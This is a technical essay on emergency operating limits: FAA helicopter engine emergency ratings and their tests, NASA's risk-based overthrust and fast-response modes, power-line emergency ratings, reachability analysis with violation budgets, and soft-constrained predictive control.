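The engine has to alert the pilot when an emergency level begins and when its time runs out. Commenters cited in the Federal Register (1995) pointed out that the draft definitions of the ratings set no maximum number of uses, and that people at a public meeting disagreed about what the maximum was meant to be. The FAA then set it at three. It also barred pilots from carrying over unused time, so a pilot who needs only 10 seconds of the first use still gets no more than 30 seconds in the second.

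Loose wording had already caused confusion about the 30-minute rating. A commenter on the 1996 rule reported that many authorities knew of misreadings that could have let crews use the rating for more than 30 minutes in total during one flight. The FAA declined to change the definition then, but in 2008 it specified "one period of use".

Certification assumes three uses as a worst case, but the FAA intends the ratings for one use per flight, during take-off or landing. It accepts that a crew may also trigger them inadvertently, for instance if an engine fails during fast cruise, when the extra power is not critical. The engine still needs the same inspection, because it wears the same amount whether or not the crew needed the power.

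The two ratings can also overlap. If the crew needs 2-minute power for 2½ minutes, the FAA counts the last half-minute as a use of the 30-second rating, even though the engine never reached the 30-second power level. The manufacturer can then prescribe the more demanding inspection or seek approval for a different one.

The engine must automatically record every use and its duration, and it must alert maintenance staff. The 2008 rule forbids designs that let the crew reset the record or the alert in flight. The 2009 guidance recommends letting only maintenance staff reset the recorder, so that nobody flies the engine again before the inspection. It also asks manufacturers to classify a failure of the recording and retrieval system as at least "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. The system does not help fly the helicopter, but a lost record could send a damaged engine back into service.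 Bell's follow-up inspection after an overtorque, by contrast, relies on a person to make the record.

After any use of either rating, mechanics must inspect and maintain the engine before the next flight. The original plan was to require an overhaul every time, but manufacturers drew on their design margins to different degrees, so the FAA now lets them tailor the work if they can validate it. The work ranges from interpreting the recorded data and entering them in the log to removing and overhauling the engine. Between these extremes, a manufacturer can bring forward the next overhaul based on the recorded temperature and time, or deduct extra cycles from the life of the rotating parts.

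### The two-hour test

To earn the ratings, an engine must first complete the ordinary 150-hour endurance test, then a supplementary test with the same parts, apart from consumables. The FAA designed the supplementary test to simulate a flight in which the crew uses the emergency power repeatedly. The engine runs through the following sequence four times without stopping.

| Step | Power | Duration |
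|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take-off | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 30-second rating | 30 seconds |
| 3 | 2-minute rating | 2 minutes |
| 4 | Highest of the 30-minute, continuous emergency and maximum continuous ratings | 5 minutes (65 in the first sequence) |
| 5 | Half of take-off power | 1 minute |
| 6 | 30-second rating | 30 seconds |
| 7 | 2-minute rating | 2 minutes |
| 8 | Idle | 1 minute |

Each of the four test sequences takes 15 minutes, except the first, which runs an hour longer, so the whole test takes two hours. The engine reaches each emergency rating eight times and must deliver full rated power every time. It spends a total of four minutes at 30-second power and 16 minutes at 2-minute power. In one flight, a crew may use each rating up to three times, for a total of a minute and a half at 30-second power and six minutes at 2-minute power. A commenter asked for eight sequences instead of four,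 but the FAA refused because it saw no technical reason for the change.

After the test, engineers take the engine apart. Some parts may be unfit for further use, which an ordinary endurance test would not allow, but the mounts, cases, bearing supports, shafts and rotors must have kept their structural integrity. The rules for an airliner's wing are similar: between limit load and ultimate load, it may be permanently deformed but must not fail.

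In a separate test, the eCFR's *Engine overtemperature test*, the engine runs at maximum speed for four minutes with gas at least 35 °F (19 °C) hotter than the 30-second limit. The turbine may be damaged as long as it does not break apart. This partly supports the decision to leave the time limit soft, since four minutes is eight times the nominal 30 seconds. But the manufacturer may use a different engine for this test, so it does not prove that a worn engine would last as long.

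For ordinary ratings, the temperature margin is 75 °F for five minutes, and the turbine must still be serviceable afterward. In 1996 the FAA also required a 75 °F margin for emergency-rated engines without an automatic temperature limiter, but only 35 °F for those with one. The load-factor rule for airliners can also allow a smaller margin when the aircraft has a limiter.

None of these tests shows whether a particular engine will still produce its emergency power after years of service, which is what matters most to a crew with a heavy load. Running the engine at that power to check would wear the parts that the check is meant to protect. The FAA therefore has manufacturers supply data that mechanics can use to extrapolate from a check at lower power. It also asks manufacturers to look for faults that such a check would miss, such as a fuel control that cannot reach its maximum flow. The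 rated power has to allow for the power the engine has lost by the third 30-second run of the two-hour test. Manufacturers must also keep evaluating engines from service, and may reduce the number they test, but not to zero.

### Setting the limit by probability of failure

The helicopter ratings set a limit in advance for each type of engine. NASA researchers have tried another method on simulated airliner engines. They chose an acceptable probability of failure, and the control computer calculated how hard it could run the engine without exceeding that probability.

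Liu, Litt and colleagues, in *Application and Evaluation of Control Modes for Risk-Based Engine Performance Enhancements*, describe two such modes for a generic engine of about 40,000 pounds of thrust. The first, overthrust, raises the maximum thrust. Extra thrust requires hotter gas and faster rotation, which make a turbine blade or rotating disc more likely to fail. US regulations require the probability of such a failure to stay below one in 100,000 per flight hour. The researchers set the emergency target at one in 1,000 per flight hour, a hundred times the normal limit.

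A statistical model estimates the risk of disc failure from the speed of the engine's core, and the risk of blade failure from core speed and turbine temperature. These estimates are used to convert the 0.001 target into a core speed limit for the disc and a curve of permitted speed and temperature combinations for the blades. When the pilot turns the mode on and pushes the throttle fully forward, the computer stops applying its usual speed and temperature limits and adds fuel until the engine reaches either the disc limit or the blade curve.

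In simulations of 180 combinations of flight condition and engine wear, the overthrust mode raised maximum thrust by 10 to 25%. At the normal maximum, the probability of failure varied greatly, because under the same temperature and speed limits a new engine on a cold day has far more margin than an old one on a hot day. With overthrust on, the probability generally settled at the target, so the risk was the same in most conditions. A fixed percentage of extra thrust could not have achieved this.

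In the exceptions among the 180 cases, the engine reached the combustor pressure limit, which the mode did not bypass, before it could reach the risk threshold. Keeping that limit hard was sensible because the model covered discs and blades and did not estimate the effects of excess combustor pressure. A risk-based limit can replace ordinary limits only for the failures that its model includes.

The second mode, faster response, shortens the time the engine takes to go from idle to full power. The main danger is compressor stall, in which the airflow through the compressor breaks down. Engine computers normally add fuel slowly enough to keep a safe stall margin. The researchers reduced that margin until the estimated probability of stall was 0.001, which corresponds to an average margin of about 2.3%. They also raised the engine's idle speed and made the fuel control react more quickly. Across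 540 combinations of flight condition and engine wear, these changes generally cut the time from idle to full power by 5 to 20%.

The two figures of 0.001 measure different things. The overthrust figure is a rate per hour, so using overthrust for less time carries less risk. The stall figure comes from variation between individual engines of the same type. In effect, about one engine in 1,000 would have too little margin for the faster acceleration, and that engine may stall every time its crew demands full power quickly.

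### The simulated emergencies

Liu and colleagues tested overthrust in 24 simulated take-offs of a twin-engine airliner weighing 185,000 pounds. In each run the aircraft accelerated at 90% throttle until something blocked the runway ahead. The autopilot then commanded full throttle and pulled the nose up, and the researchers measured how far the aircraft travelled before it cleared 50 feet. They varied where along the runway the obstruction was detected, using six distances, and ran the tests with new and worn-out engines and with the emergency modes on and off.

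When the obstruction was detected 1,500 feet into the run, overthrust shortened the distance by about 150 feet. The gain was the same for new and worn engines, but worn engines needed it more because their exhaust was already close to its normal temperature limit at 90% throttle, so going to 100% added very little thrust. With overthrust, worn engines performed slightly better than new engines without it.

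The emergency modes saved the most distance early in the takeoff run, when the crew needed them least. At 60 knots, they saved more than 250 feet, but the aircraft still needed at least 2,200 feet more to clear a height of 50 feet, and the crew might have been able to stop within that distance. At higher speeds, when braking was no longer realistic, overthrust had less time to build up extra speed and saved less distance.

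An earlier NASA study, *Flight Simulator Evaluation of Enhanced Propulsion Control Modes for Emergency Operation* (Litt, Sowers and colleagues, 2012), reported a much larger figure. A pilot flew take-offs in a simulated four-engine transport, and overthrust shortened them by about 1,000 feet. But overthrust was on from the start of the roll, because a pilot who knew that an obstruction was coming would have reacted unnaturally fast. The researchers noted that in a real emergency the crew would switch it on later and gain less. The 1,000-foot figure better fits a crew that knows before the roll that the runway is short, and such a crew would do better not to take off.

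The pilot found overthrust hard to judge in flight because the mode rescaled the throttle, so the same lever position gave different thrust with the mode on or off. The researchers attributed this to the limits of their hardware. The pilot also found an unplanned use for the mode, adding extra thrust just before touchdown to slow the descent, and called it very useful. This may be good airmanship in a crippled aircraft, but it also resembles how the OH-6A crews treated their torque limit. A helicopter's emergency rating starts when an engine fails, whereas NASA's modes start when the pilot flips a switch, so only the pilot's judgement prevents routine use.

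Faster response matters most when the engines have to steer the aircraft. Liu and colleagues froze all the control surfaces of their simulated airliner at 5,000 feet and flew it by engine thrust alone. With normal engines, the autopilot could not level off after a descent, and the aircraft's height and speed swung more and more widely. With the emergency modes on, the aircraft followed almost the same path as an undamaged one.

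The results with a human pilot were weaker. He flew the climb and descent five times, not knowing when the modes were on. Two of his three runs with normal engines went into the same swings, and neither of the two with the emergency modes did. If the modes made no difference, both failures would fall among the normal-engine runs by chance three times in ten. He kept control in all six further runs that involved turns, with or without the modes, because he turned more gently than the autopilot. The engine-only autopilot was also simple, and its fixed settings did not suit slow engines. A better-tuned autopilot might have achieved part of the benefit with no added risk of stall.

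All these results come from computer models and a ground simulator. Nobody ran a real engine to the risk threshold, so the figure of one failure in 1,000 hours is a prediction from the same kind of model used to set the limit.

### Weighing the engine against the crash

If an engine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. At 0.001 failures per hour, the probability that an engine fails during one minute of overthrust is therefore about 0.001/60, or 1 in 60,000. If both engines of a twin-engine airliner are in overthrust for that minute, the probability that at least one fails is about 1 in 30,000.

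Using the mode lowers the total risk if

Δ > n × λ × t × c

where Δ is the fall in crash probability that the extra thrust buys, n is the number of engines, and c is the probability that an engine failure causes a crash. (Strictly, λ should be the increase over the normal failure rate, but the normal rate is too small to matter here.) Setting c to 1 is pessimistic, since an airliner can usually fly on one engine. Even so, suppose that an aircraft has a 50% chance of hitting an obstruction and overthrust reduces it to 49%. The gain of 0.01 is 300 times the engine risk. On these figures a crew in real danger should use the extra thrust even if it helps only a little.

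The decision may change if the failure model is wrong. The model has to predict rare failures in conditions that engines seldom meet, so it could conceivably be off by a factor of ten or more. The table gives the chance that at least one of two engines fails.

| True failure rate per engine, per hour | One minute of overthrust | Ten minutes of overthrust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (the design target) | 0.000033 | 0.00033 |
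| 0.01 | 0.00033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.033 |

If the true rate is a hundred times the target, a gain of 0.01 still justifies one minute but not ten, and a gain of 0.001 would not justify even one.

The calculation assumes that the risk per hour is constant. But a disc with a hidden crack may burst as soon as it passes its normal speed. Most of the risk would then come in the first seconds, and stopping early would do little to reduce it. If the risk were 0.001 per use instead of per hour, one minute would carry 60 times the calculated risk. Both engines also run under the same model, so if it underestimates the danger for one, it probably does so for the other. The chance of losing both is then far higher than if the failures were independent. A designer could reduce this danger by using overthrust on only one engine, but the rudder would have to be able to correct the uneven thrust.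 If a crew uses the mode repeatedly, the risks add up, so the total across uses needs a limit as well as each use.

Wrongly detecting an emergency can do more harm than engine failures during real ones. If there was no obstruction, a single use of overthrust adds a 1 in 30,000 chance of engine failure and requires an inspection. That is tolerable for one flight, but an automatic trigger would operate on every take-off in a fleet. Suppose it activates wrongly once in 10,000 take-offs, while a real obstruction that overthrust could help with occurs once in 10 million, and using the mode then prevents 0.01 crashes on average. Per billion take-offs, false alarms would cause about 3.3 engine failures and the mode would prevent one crash. The mode would therefore do more harm than good if c, the probability that an engine failure ends in a crash, is above about 0.3.

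A worse mistake is to choose overthrust when braking would have been safer. Suppose that at 60 knots, braking carries a 5% chance of a collision and flying on with overthrust carries a 30% chance. If the crew continues because the extra power is available, the risk of a collision rises by 25 percentage points, about 7,500 times the risk of an engine failure. The rule for when to use the mode therefore matters much more than whether the engine's failure target is 0.001 or 0.0001. Liu and colleagues suggest adding the modes to the guidelines for such emergencies, and argue that expressing the limit as a probability makes this easier.

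### Power lines

Electricity grid operators have a similar permission. A transmission line typically has a normal rating, which it can carry indefinitely, and one or more emergency ratings, which it can carry for a set time, often a few hours for the lower and around 15 minutes for the higher. Operators usually need the emergency ratings when a neighbouring line goes out of service and its current shifts onto the remaining lines. They must then reduce the current before the time runs out, by changing which power stations run or, if necessary, cutting off customers.

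These ratings limit the wire's temperature. Current heats the wire, which expands and sags towards the ground and the trees. In a simple model, the heating is proportional to the square of the current, and the wire approaches its final temperature exponentially. For example, suppose a line at its normal rating would settle at 60 °C above the air temperature, which is also its safe maximum. It has been carrying 70% of that current, so it is 29 °C above the air. If the current jumps to 120%, the wire would eventually settle at 86 °C above the air. With a time constant of 15 minutes, it passes the 60 °C limit after about eleven and a half minutes.

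The time limit therefore serves a different purpose on a power line than on a helicopter engine. The engine's computer controls temperature directly, so running past the 30 seconds uses up more of the engine's life without taking its temperature over the limit. Only the operators can keep a wire's temperature down, by reducing the current, so an overrun takes the line past its hard limit. They have longer to act if the wire starts cooler or has more wind to cool it, and may have only a few minutes if the line is already close to its normal rating.

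## Budgets for time spent outside the nominal limits

A 30-second engine rating limits how long a crew may use emergency power, but it doesn't guarantee that 30 seconds will be enough. Mballo and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find the situations in which the emergency can be over in time. The designer chooses a violation budget of Q seconds. A program then finds every starting state from which a controller can reach its target without spending more than Q seconds in the degraded region, however the wind varies within set bounds.

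### Working backward from touchdown

Reachability analysis calculates which states can lead to a target. It works backward from the target because forward simulation cannot cover every combination of commands and gusts. For a landing, the program first marks every acceptable touchdown state. It then steps back a fraction of a second and marks each state inside the hard limits from which some command leads into the marked region, however the wind blows in that time. It repeats this step until the marked region stops growing. From any state still unmarked, some pattern of wind prevents an acceptable landing within the hard limits, whatever commands the controller chooses.

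The problem is modeled as a game between the controller and the wind, in which the wind can depend on the controller's current command but not on later ones. Real wind is not adversarial, but a controller that can cope with the worst wind within the bounds can also cope with anything milder. The guarantee covers each landing, whereas budgets in machine learning often hold only on average over many runs.

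A state belongs to the safe set if, against every such wind, the controller can find commands and a touchdown time τ that bring the aircraft to the target inside its soft limits. The aircraft must stay inside every hard limit until then, and its time outside the soft limits must satisfy

∫₀^τ I(s) ds ≤ Q

where I(s) is 1 while the aircraft is outside a soft limit and 0 while it is inside. With soft limits of 66 and 78 metres per second, an aircraft that spends two seconds at 64, recovers, and later spends one second at 80 has used three seconds.

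For each state, the program stores a number instead of a simple mark. The number is the largest of four quantities: the worst overshoot of a hard limit, the distance outside the soft limits at touchdown, the amount by which the budget is exceeded, and the distance from the target. The program stores the smallest value the controller can guarantee in the worst-case wind. If that value is zero or less, a safe landing is possible from that state. The stored values satisfy a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, the type of differential equation that gives the method its name. The controller can compute its best command from how the values change between neighbouring states.

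### Counting down the seconds

An aircraft at 63 metres per second with four seconds of budget left is in a better position than one at the same speed with none. Height, speed and path angle do not capture this difference, so Mballo and colleagues add a state variable, z, for the remaining budget. It starts at Q and changes at the rate

dz/ds = −1 outside the soft limits, 0 inside them.

The landing is within budget if z is still at or above zero at touchdown. Because z is part of the state, one calculation covers every budget up to the full length of the descent. It also gives the smallest sufficient budget from each state. A controller could start with that budget instead of the largest one the rules permit, and so avoid unnecessary time outside the nominal limits.

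With Q = 0, the method reduces to the ordinary problem in which every limit is hard. Even a momentary excursion would exceed the budget, because the aircraft's state changes continuously. If the aircraft is outside a limit at one instant, it is also outside for a short time around that instant, and that time makes the integral positive.

The countdown is an older idea. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) proposed adding the remaining budget to the state. Takei, Chen and colleagues applied the technique in *Optimal control with reset-renewable resources* (2011) to problems such as moving a robot past an enemy observer. In one of their small networks, the minimum-cost route from a certain point has a cost of 5 but passes through four exposed points. If the route may pass through at most three, the minimum cost is 6.

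Takei and colleagues also let the budget refill whenever the robot enters a safe area, which limits each continuous stay outside instead of the total time. Refills make the problem harder to compute. When the budget can only fall, a program can solve for the lowest budgets first and use those results to solve for higher ones. Refills make the results for low and full budgets depend on each other, and in continuous problems the program has to repeat the calculation until the results agree. A refilling budget suits a part that cools down fully between uses, but it would not account for fatigue, which accumulates.

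Another precursor is the "time crisis" problem of minimising the time a system spends outside a set of constraints (Bayen and Pfeiffer, 2019, *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*). It uses the same integral but has no hard limit beyond the soft one and no wind acting against the controller. Mballo and colleagues combine the integral, the hard limit and the opposing wind in one guarantee.

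### A one-second landing

In their first example, which is simple enough to check by hand, a vehicle that moves only up and down must land within one second, touching down at no more than 1 metre per second. Its thrust can accelerate it by up to 60 metres per second squared in either direction, and the wind by up to 10. The hard speed limit is 15 metres per second and the soft limit is 10.

In the worst wind, the vehicle can brake at 60 − 9.8 − 10 = 40.2 metres per second squared. Suppose it starts at the highest downward speed its budget allows and brakes as late as it can. The target includes heights up to 0.7 metres, and the figures below include these heights.

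| Budget | Starting speed | Greatest starting height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10 m/s | 9.7 m |
| 0.3 seconds | 15 m/s | 10.9 m |
| 0.6 seconds | 15 m/s | 12.4 m |

Between the last two rows, each extra tenth of a second at 15 metres per second instead of 10 adds half a metre. In the simulated flights of Mballo and colleagues, the vehicle with the smaller budget likewise leaves the hard speed limit earlier.

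The vehicle needs the budget only because of its deadline. With two seconds instead of one, it could start at 10 metres per second from the full 18 metres that the example allows and never exceed the soft limit. A designer who calculates how large an exceedance the vehicle needs should therefore also check whether the deadline is necessary.

### Landing without engines

The deadline matters less in the DC-9 example, where Mballo and colleagues set it at ten seconds because the safe set had stopped growing by then. The margin between the hard and soft limits at low speed follows an FAA recommendation to stay clear of the stall, and the margin at high speed reduces fatigue.

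| Budget | What the aircraft may do | Guaranteed landings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Stay between 66 and 78 m/s throughout | Only from below roughly 22 m |
| 5 seconds | Spend up to five seconds between 61 and 66 or between 78 and 83 m/s | From more states, including higher ones |
| 10 seconds | Spend the whole descent there, if it is back between 66 and 78 m/s at touchdown | From the most states |

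A ten-second budget can't run out before the ten-second deadline, so the last row shows what the hard limits alone allow. The five-second budget is the only one that lets the aircraft spend time in the degraded region but limits how long it may stay.

Kinetic energy probably explains most of the gain. The aircraft must still be moving at 66 metres per second or more at touchdown, so the kinetic energy it can lose to drag is proportional to V² − 66². This difference is 1,728 for a start at 78 metres per second and 2,533 for a start at 83, or 47% more. An aircraft that starts faster can therefore glide for longer and descend from a greater height.

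Mballo and colleagues simulated one flight from each of the three sets in the worst wind. Each flight landed inside the hard limits and within its budget. These simulations are a useful check on the software, but the claim about all other starting states depends on the calculation.

### Charging by severity

A clock treats 65.9 metres per second like 61.1, although the second is almost at the stall. In their June 2026 paper, Mballo and colleagues replace the clock with the penalty described earlier, written as a cost rate ℓ that is zero in the nominal region. The controller must now keep

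∫₀^τ ℓ(s, x(s)) ds ≤ Q

where x(s) is the aircraft's state at time s. The speed limits in this paper are slightly different, at 61 and 84 metres per second for the hard limits and 66 and 79 for the soft ones. Starting heights go up to 36 metres instead of 40.

For these limits, the cost rate in their example comes to

ℓ = 1 − exp(−K × d / 5)

where d is how far the speed is beyond the soft limit, in metres per second, and K grows with a strictness parameter, λ. The table shows two illustrative values of K with a budget of 5.

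| Distance beyond the soft limit | Cost per second, K = 1 | Time until the budget runs out | Cost per second, K = 5 | Time until the budget runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.18 | 28 seconds | 0.63 | 7.9 seconds |
| 5 m/s | 0.63 | 7.9 seconds | 0.99 | 5.0 seconds |

The weighted budget is used up at a rate of at most one per second. For the same limits and the same Q, it therefore allows at least as much time outside the nominal limits as the plain clock does, and it approaches the clock as λ increases.

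The exponential penalty rises most steeply at the soft limit and then flattens, so with K = 5, flying 5 metres per second beyond the limit is penalised only about 1.6 times as much as flying 1 metre per second beyond it. The formula therefore only partly does what Mballo and colleagues intended, which was to penalise small departures very little and larger ones much more. Damage often rises more steeply the further a system goes past its limit. In the turbine-blade example, 20 extra degrees doubled the rate at which the blade's life ran out, and further heating would increase that rate again. The theory also covers penalties that steepen with distance, such as one proportional to d², which a designer with suitable data could use instead.

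### Why a stricter cost can only shrink the envelope

A stricter cost function can only remove states from the envelope. If a flight lands within budget under a strict cost function, the same commands in the same wind produce the same flight under a more lenient one, and no second of it adds more to the total than before. The total still fits the budget, so every starting state that is safe under the strict function is also safe under the lenient one.

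Mballo and colleagues also prove that the envelope changes continuously with λ. A small change in λ alters the total by at most the length of the descent times the change in λ, so the edge of the envelope can move only a little. Without this property, rounding λ from 3.66 to 3.7 might remove a large part of the envelope without the designer noticing.

These two results make the search for λ simple. The designer first decides how much of the degraded region the envelope may include, which in the example is at most 35% by volume. As λ rises, that share falls or stays the same, and so does the greatest height from which a landing is safe. The best choice is therefore the smallest λ that meets the 35% limit.

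The program finds λ by repeatedly halving the search range. If the range starts as 0 to 25, the first trial is 12.5, which is stricter than necessary. The next trial, 6.25, is also too strict, but 3.125 allows more than 35%, so the answer lies between 3.125 and 6.25. Ten halvings would narrow the range to about 0.02, but each one requires repeating the whole backward calculation. If several values give exactly 35%, a second search finds the smallest. With Q = 5, Mballo and colleagues obtained λ = 3.66 and a maximum safe height of 33.46 metres.

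The 35% is a share of the possible combinations of speed, path angle and height. It does not limit the time a flight spends in the degraded region or the damage that results. A state 1 metre per second beyond the soft limit counts as much as one just short of the stall. Mballo and colleagues suggest that future work measure the worst flight instead, which would be closer to what an operator wants to know.

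They also found that at 30 metres, every safe starting state was already in the degraded region for all three values of λ they compared. An aircraft flying at a nominal speed at that height when its engines failed would therefore have no guarantee, even if the controller could exceed the soft limits from then on. The safe states are presumably the fast ones, so an aircraft would have to be flying above its nominal maximum speed before the engines failed to be covered at 30 metres.

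### How far the calculation can be trusted

This result depends partly on the model's three-degree limit on the descent path, which Mballo and colleagues treat as hard. A pilot without engines would normally lower the nose and trade height for speed. At three degrees, gravity adds about 0.5 metres per second of speed each second, and at six degrees about twice as much. A steeper path might not help from every height, because it would need a sharper flare before touchdown. Still, the sets would be different if the path angle also had a soft limit. The result depends as much on which limits the designer softens as on the size of the budget.

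The "worst" wind is also fairly mild. It exerts at most 10,000 newtons along the flight path of a 60,000-kilogram aircraft, which changes the speed by no more than 0.17 metres per second each second, or 1.7 metres per second over the full ten seconds. A strong gust near the ground can change it by more than that almost at once. The model also assumes that the pilot can set the angle of attack instantly. On the other hand, it leaves out the reduction in drag close to the ground, which would probably let the aircraft glide further. These errors have opposing effects, so the figure of 22 metres could be too high or too low for a real DC-9.

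More detailed models require much more computation because the program stores its numbers on a grid, and every new state variable multiplies the number of grid points. With 100 points per variable, the aircraft's three variables and the budget need 100 million points. Fully describing a rigid aircraft's motion takes 12 variables, which with the budget would need 10²⁶ points. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), grid methods can handle roughly six variables on standard hardware. Each budget is one variable, so separate budgets for speed, torque and temperature would leave room for only about three others.

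Neural networks can replace the grid. Feng and Sahin (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, reported accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 variables and used their method to keep a small physical car from colliding. But a network only approximates the true values, and the *Unified Overview* warns that the guarantees of the exact method do not automatically carry over. One response, described in *ConDR* (2026), is to train the network to overestimate the unsafe region so that its errors are on the cautious side. These methods deal with ordinary reachability, and someone would still have to show that they work with a budget.

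The nonzero budgets in the 2025 paper also rely on an approximation. The clock starts abruptly at the soft limit, but standard solvers need quantities that change gradually. Mballo and colleagues therefore used a ramp of width ε, with the clock running at half speed when the state is ε/2 beyond the limit and at full speed from ε onward. The ramp undercounts time just outside the limit, so the budget lasts too long. They prove that an extra safety margin can correct for this, but finding the exact margin at each of the 90,000 combinations of height and speed on their grid took too much computation.

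They used a fixed margin of 0.001 instead. They prove that once ε is small enough, the error exceeds this margin only in a tiny part of the state space. To find a small enough ε, they reduced it until the computed sets stopped changing, at about 1, and then used 0.001. This check is weaker than it looks because the speed points on their grid are about 0.13 metres per second apart. A much narrower ramp fits between two neighbouring points, so narrowing it further can hardly change the result. The practical danger is small, since a vehicle 0.001 metres per second over a soft limit comes to no harm. But the sets with a nonzero budget are close numerical estimates rather than proven results.

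The case of Q = 0 has firmer support because the ramp introduces no error there. Mballo and colleagues computed that set with both the new method and the standard one, and compared the results at 50,000 points along the boundary. The largest difference was 0.0017 of the grid's width, equivalent to 0.07 metres per second or about 4 centimetres of height.

### Who sets the budget, and from what data

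Mballo and colleagues let the user choose Q. Their values of 5 and 10 seconds and the 35% figure illustrate the method and are not based on measurements of damage. They list designing the cost function and making the budgets change with the aircraft's condition as important next steps.

For a part that wears, the data could supply both numbers. The cost rate would be the fraction of the part's life lost per second, and Q the fraction the operator is willing to lose in one emergency. The turbine blade that lasts 10 hours at 1,300 kelvin loses 1/36,000 of its life each second. At 1,320 kelvin, it lasts 4.8 hours and loses about 1/17,300 each second. If the manufacturer allowed an emergency to use up 0.1% of the blade's life, the crew would have 36 seconds at 1,300 kelvin or 17 seconds at 1,320. The manufacturer could test such figures on a stand, and a regulator could check them.

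A budget for airspeed is harder to set. The danger at 62 metres per second is a stall, not wear, and the calculated risk is zero because the controller keeps the aircraft above 61 in every wind the model includes. The margin up to 66 covers what the model leaves out, such as stronger gusts and faulty airspeed readings. A budget for time spent in that margin therefore limits exposure to errors in the model. The model cannot be used to estimate how likely those errors are, so setting Q would require records of real gusts and sensor faults near the ground. At the fast end, the concern is fatigue, so a second there carries a different risk but counts against the same budget. Two budgets would track the dangers separately but require another state variable.

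The crew also has to be able to use the budget. Pilots can follow a countdown in seconds, but a severity-weighted budget of 5 might last 5 seconds or 28, depending on how they fly. The aircraft would therefore have to calculate and display how much remains.

If the wind is worse than modelled, the budget may run out while the aircraft is still a few metres above the runway. The controller should then continue the landing, because forcing the speed back inside the soft limits could cause the crash that permission to exceed them was meant to prevent.

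## Controllers that relax a limit when not all limits can be met

A controller that continues a landing after its budget has run out must choose which limit to break and by how much. In many machines, a program makes this choice repeatedly while the machine runs, as part of computing the next command.

### Planning ahead and finding no plan

The usual method is model predictive control. At each step, the program measures the machine's state and uses a model to predict where different sequences of commands would take it over the next few seconds. Among the sequences that stay inside every limit, it picks the one that minimizes an objective, typically the sum of squared distances from the desired state plus the effort spent. It sends only the first command, then measures again and makes a new plan. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (Jerez, Goulart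 and colleagues, 2013) presents circuit designs that can do this more than a million times a second.

An actuator generally cannot exceed its limits, so limits on commands stay hard. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, warn that making limits on the state hard as well can leave the optimization problem without a solution after a disturbance.

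Suppose a drone must stay below 100 metres and can accelerate downward at no more than 5 metres per second squared. A gust leaves it at 99.8 metres, climbing at 2 metres per second. Even at full downward acceleration it rises another 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 metres, to 100.2. Every plan breaks the height limit, so the program returns no command, although a human pilot would accelerate downward as hard as possible.

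The program could drop the height limit for the first part of the plan until it finds a solution. Zeilinger and colleagues warn that this can lead to large violations, because the calculation does nothing to keep them small. The more common remedy is the slack variable described earlier, with a penalty for using it.

### What a violation should cost

Suppose a program has to minimise (x − 12)² while keeping x at or below 10. The solution is x = 10, though it would be 12 without the limit. To soften the limit, the designer replaces it with x ≤ 10 + s, where the slack s cannot be negative, and adds a penalty on s to the quantity being minimised. The original limit can be met here, so any slack in the solution is a needless violation.

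| Penalty | Chosen x |
|---|---|
| 3s | 10.5 |
| 4s, or any larger linear weight | 10 |
| 100s² | about 10.02 |
| 10,000s² | about 10.0002 |

At x = 10, moving slightly past the limit lowers the original objective at a rate of 4 per unit of x. A linear penalty with weight 3 adds less than this, so the solution moves past the limit to x = 10.5, where the rate has fallen to 3. With a weight of 4 or more, the penalty at least offsets the reduction, so the solution stays at x = 10. A quadratic penalty has zero slope at s = 0, so it adds almost nothing for a very small violation. With weight w, the violation is 2/(1 + w), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero.

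The gain of 4 per unit is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the limit is loosened. According to Jerez and colleagues, if a problem is convex (roughly, has no false minima) and the linear weight is greater than the largest multiplier, the softened problem has the same solution as the original whenever the original has one. Engineers call such a penalty exact. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) applied exact penalties to predictive control in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*.

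The weight is hard to choose because the multiplier depends on the situation. If the target in the example moves from 12 to 20, the multiplier rises from 4 to 20, and a weight of 4 gives x = 18, which exceeds the limit by 8. A predictive controller needs a weight above the largest multiplier across all starting states that have a valid plan. Jerez and colleagues say that designers generally do not know this number in advance and treat the weight as a tuning parameter.

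*An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a very large penalty weight may do harm, and *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) notes that large quadratic penalties can weaken the stability of existing soft-constrained designs. A stable controller brings the machine back to its target. Designers usually prove stability by showing that the cost of the best plan falls at every step, which requires each plan to end in a "terminal set" of states where a simple control rule can take over.

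Zeilinger and colleagues explain why ordinary softening breaks this proof. If the designer softens the terminal set too, a plan may end in a state where the simple rule would require more than the actuators can give. Even where the rule works, the penalties for breaking state limits may make the total cost rise. They instead enlarge the terminal set by a restricted amount, so that the actuators' limits are still met, and use separate slack for the plan and for the point it is heading towards. The machine then returns to its target from any state that has a plan. Under continuing disturbances, it stays near the target, within a region that depends on the size of the disturbances.

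The designer can also cap the slack, for example in HILO-MPC, the software described in *Flexible development and evaluation of machine-learning-supported optimal control and estimation methods* (2022). A large enough disturbance can then leave the optimization problem with no solution again.

A plan with zero slack can also briefly break a limit between sample points. *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems* (2023) points out that programs typically check limits only at those points. If a drone with a height limit of 100 metres is exactly at the limit at two checks half a second apart, and accelerates downward at 5 metres per second squared throughout, it peaks about 16 centimetres above the limit between them.

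### Barrier functions with slack

A control barrier function restricts the next command without planning ahead. It assigns each state a number h, which is positive inside a limit, zero on it and negative outside. The controller may only choose commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The machine can approach the limit quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer. At each instant, a small optimisation finds the permitted command closest to the one the machine would otherwise follow. (Engineers can use the same calculation to filter another controller's commands.)

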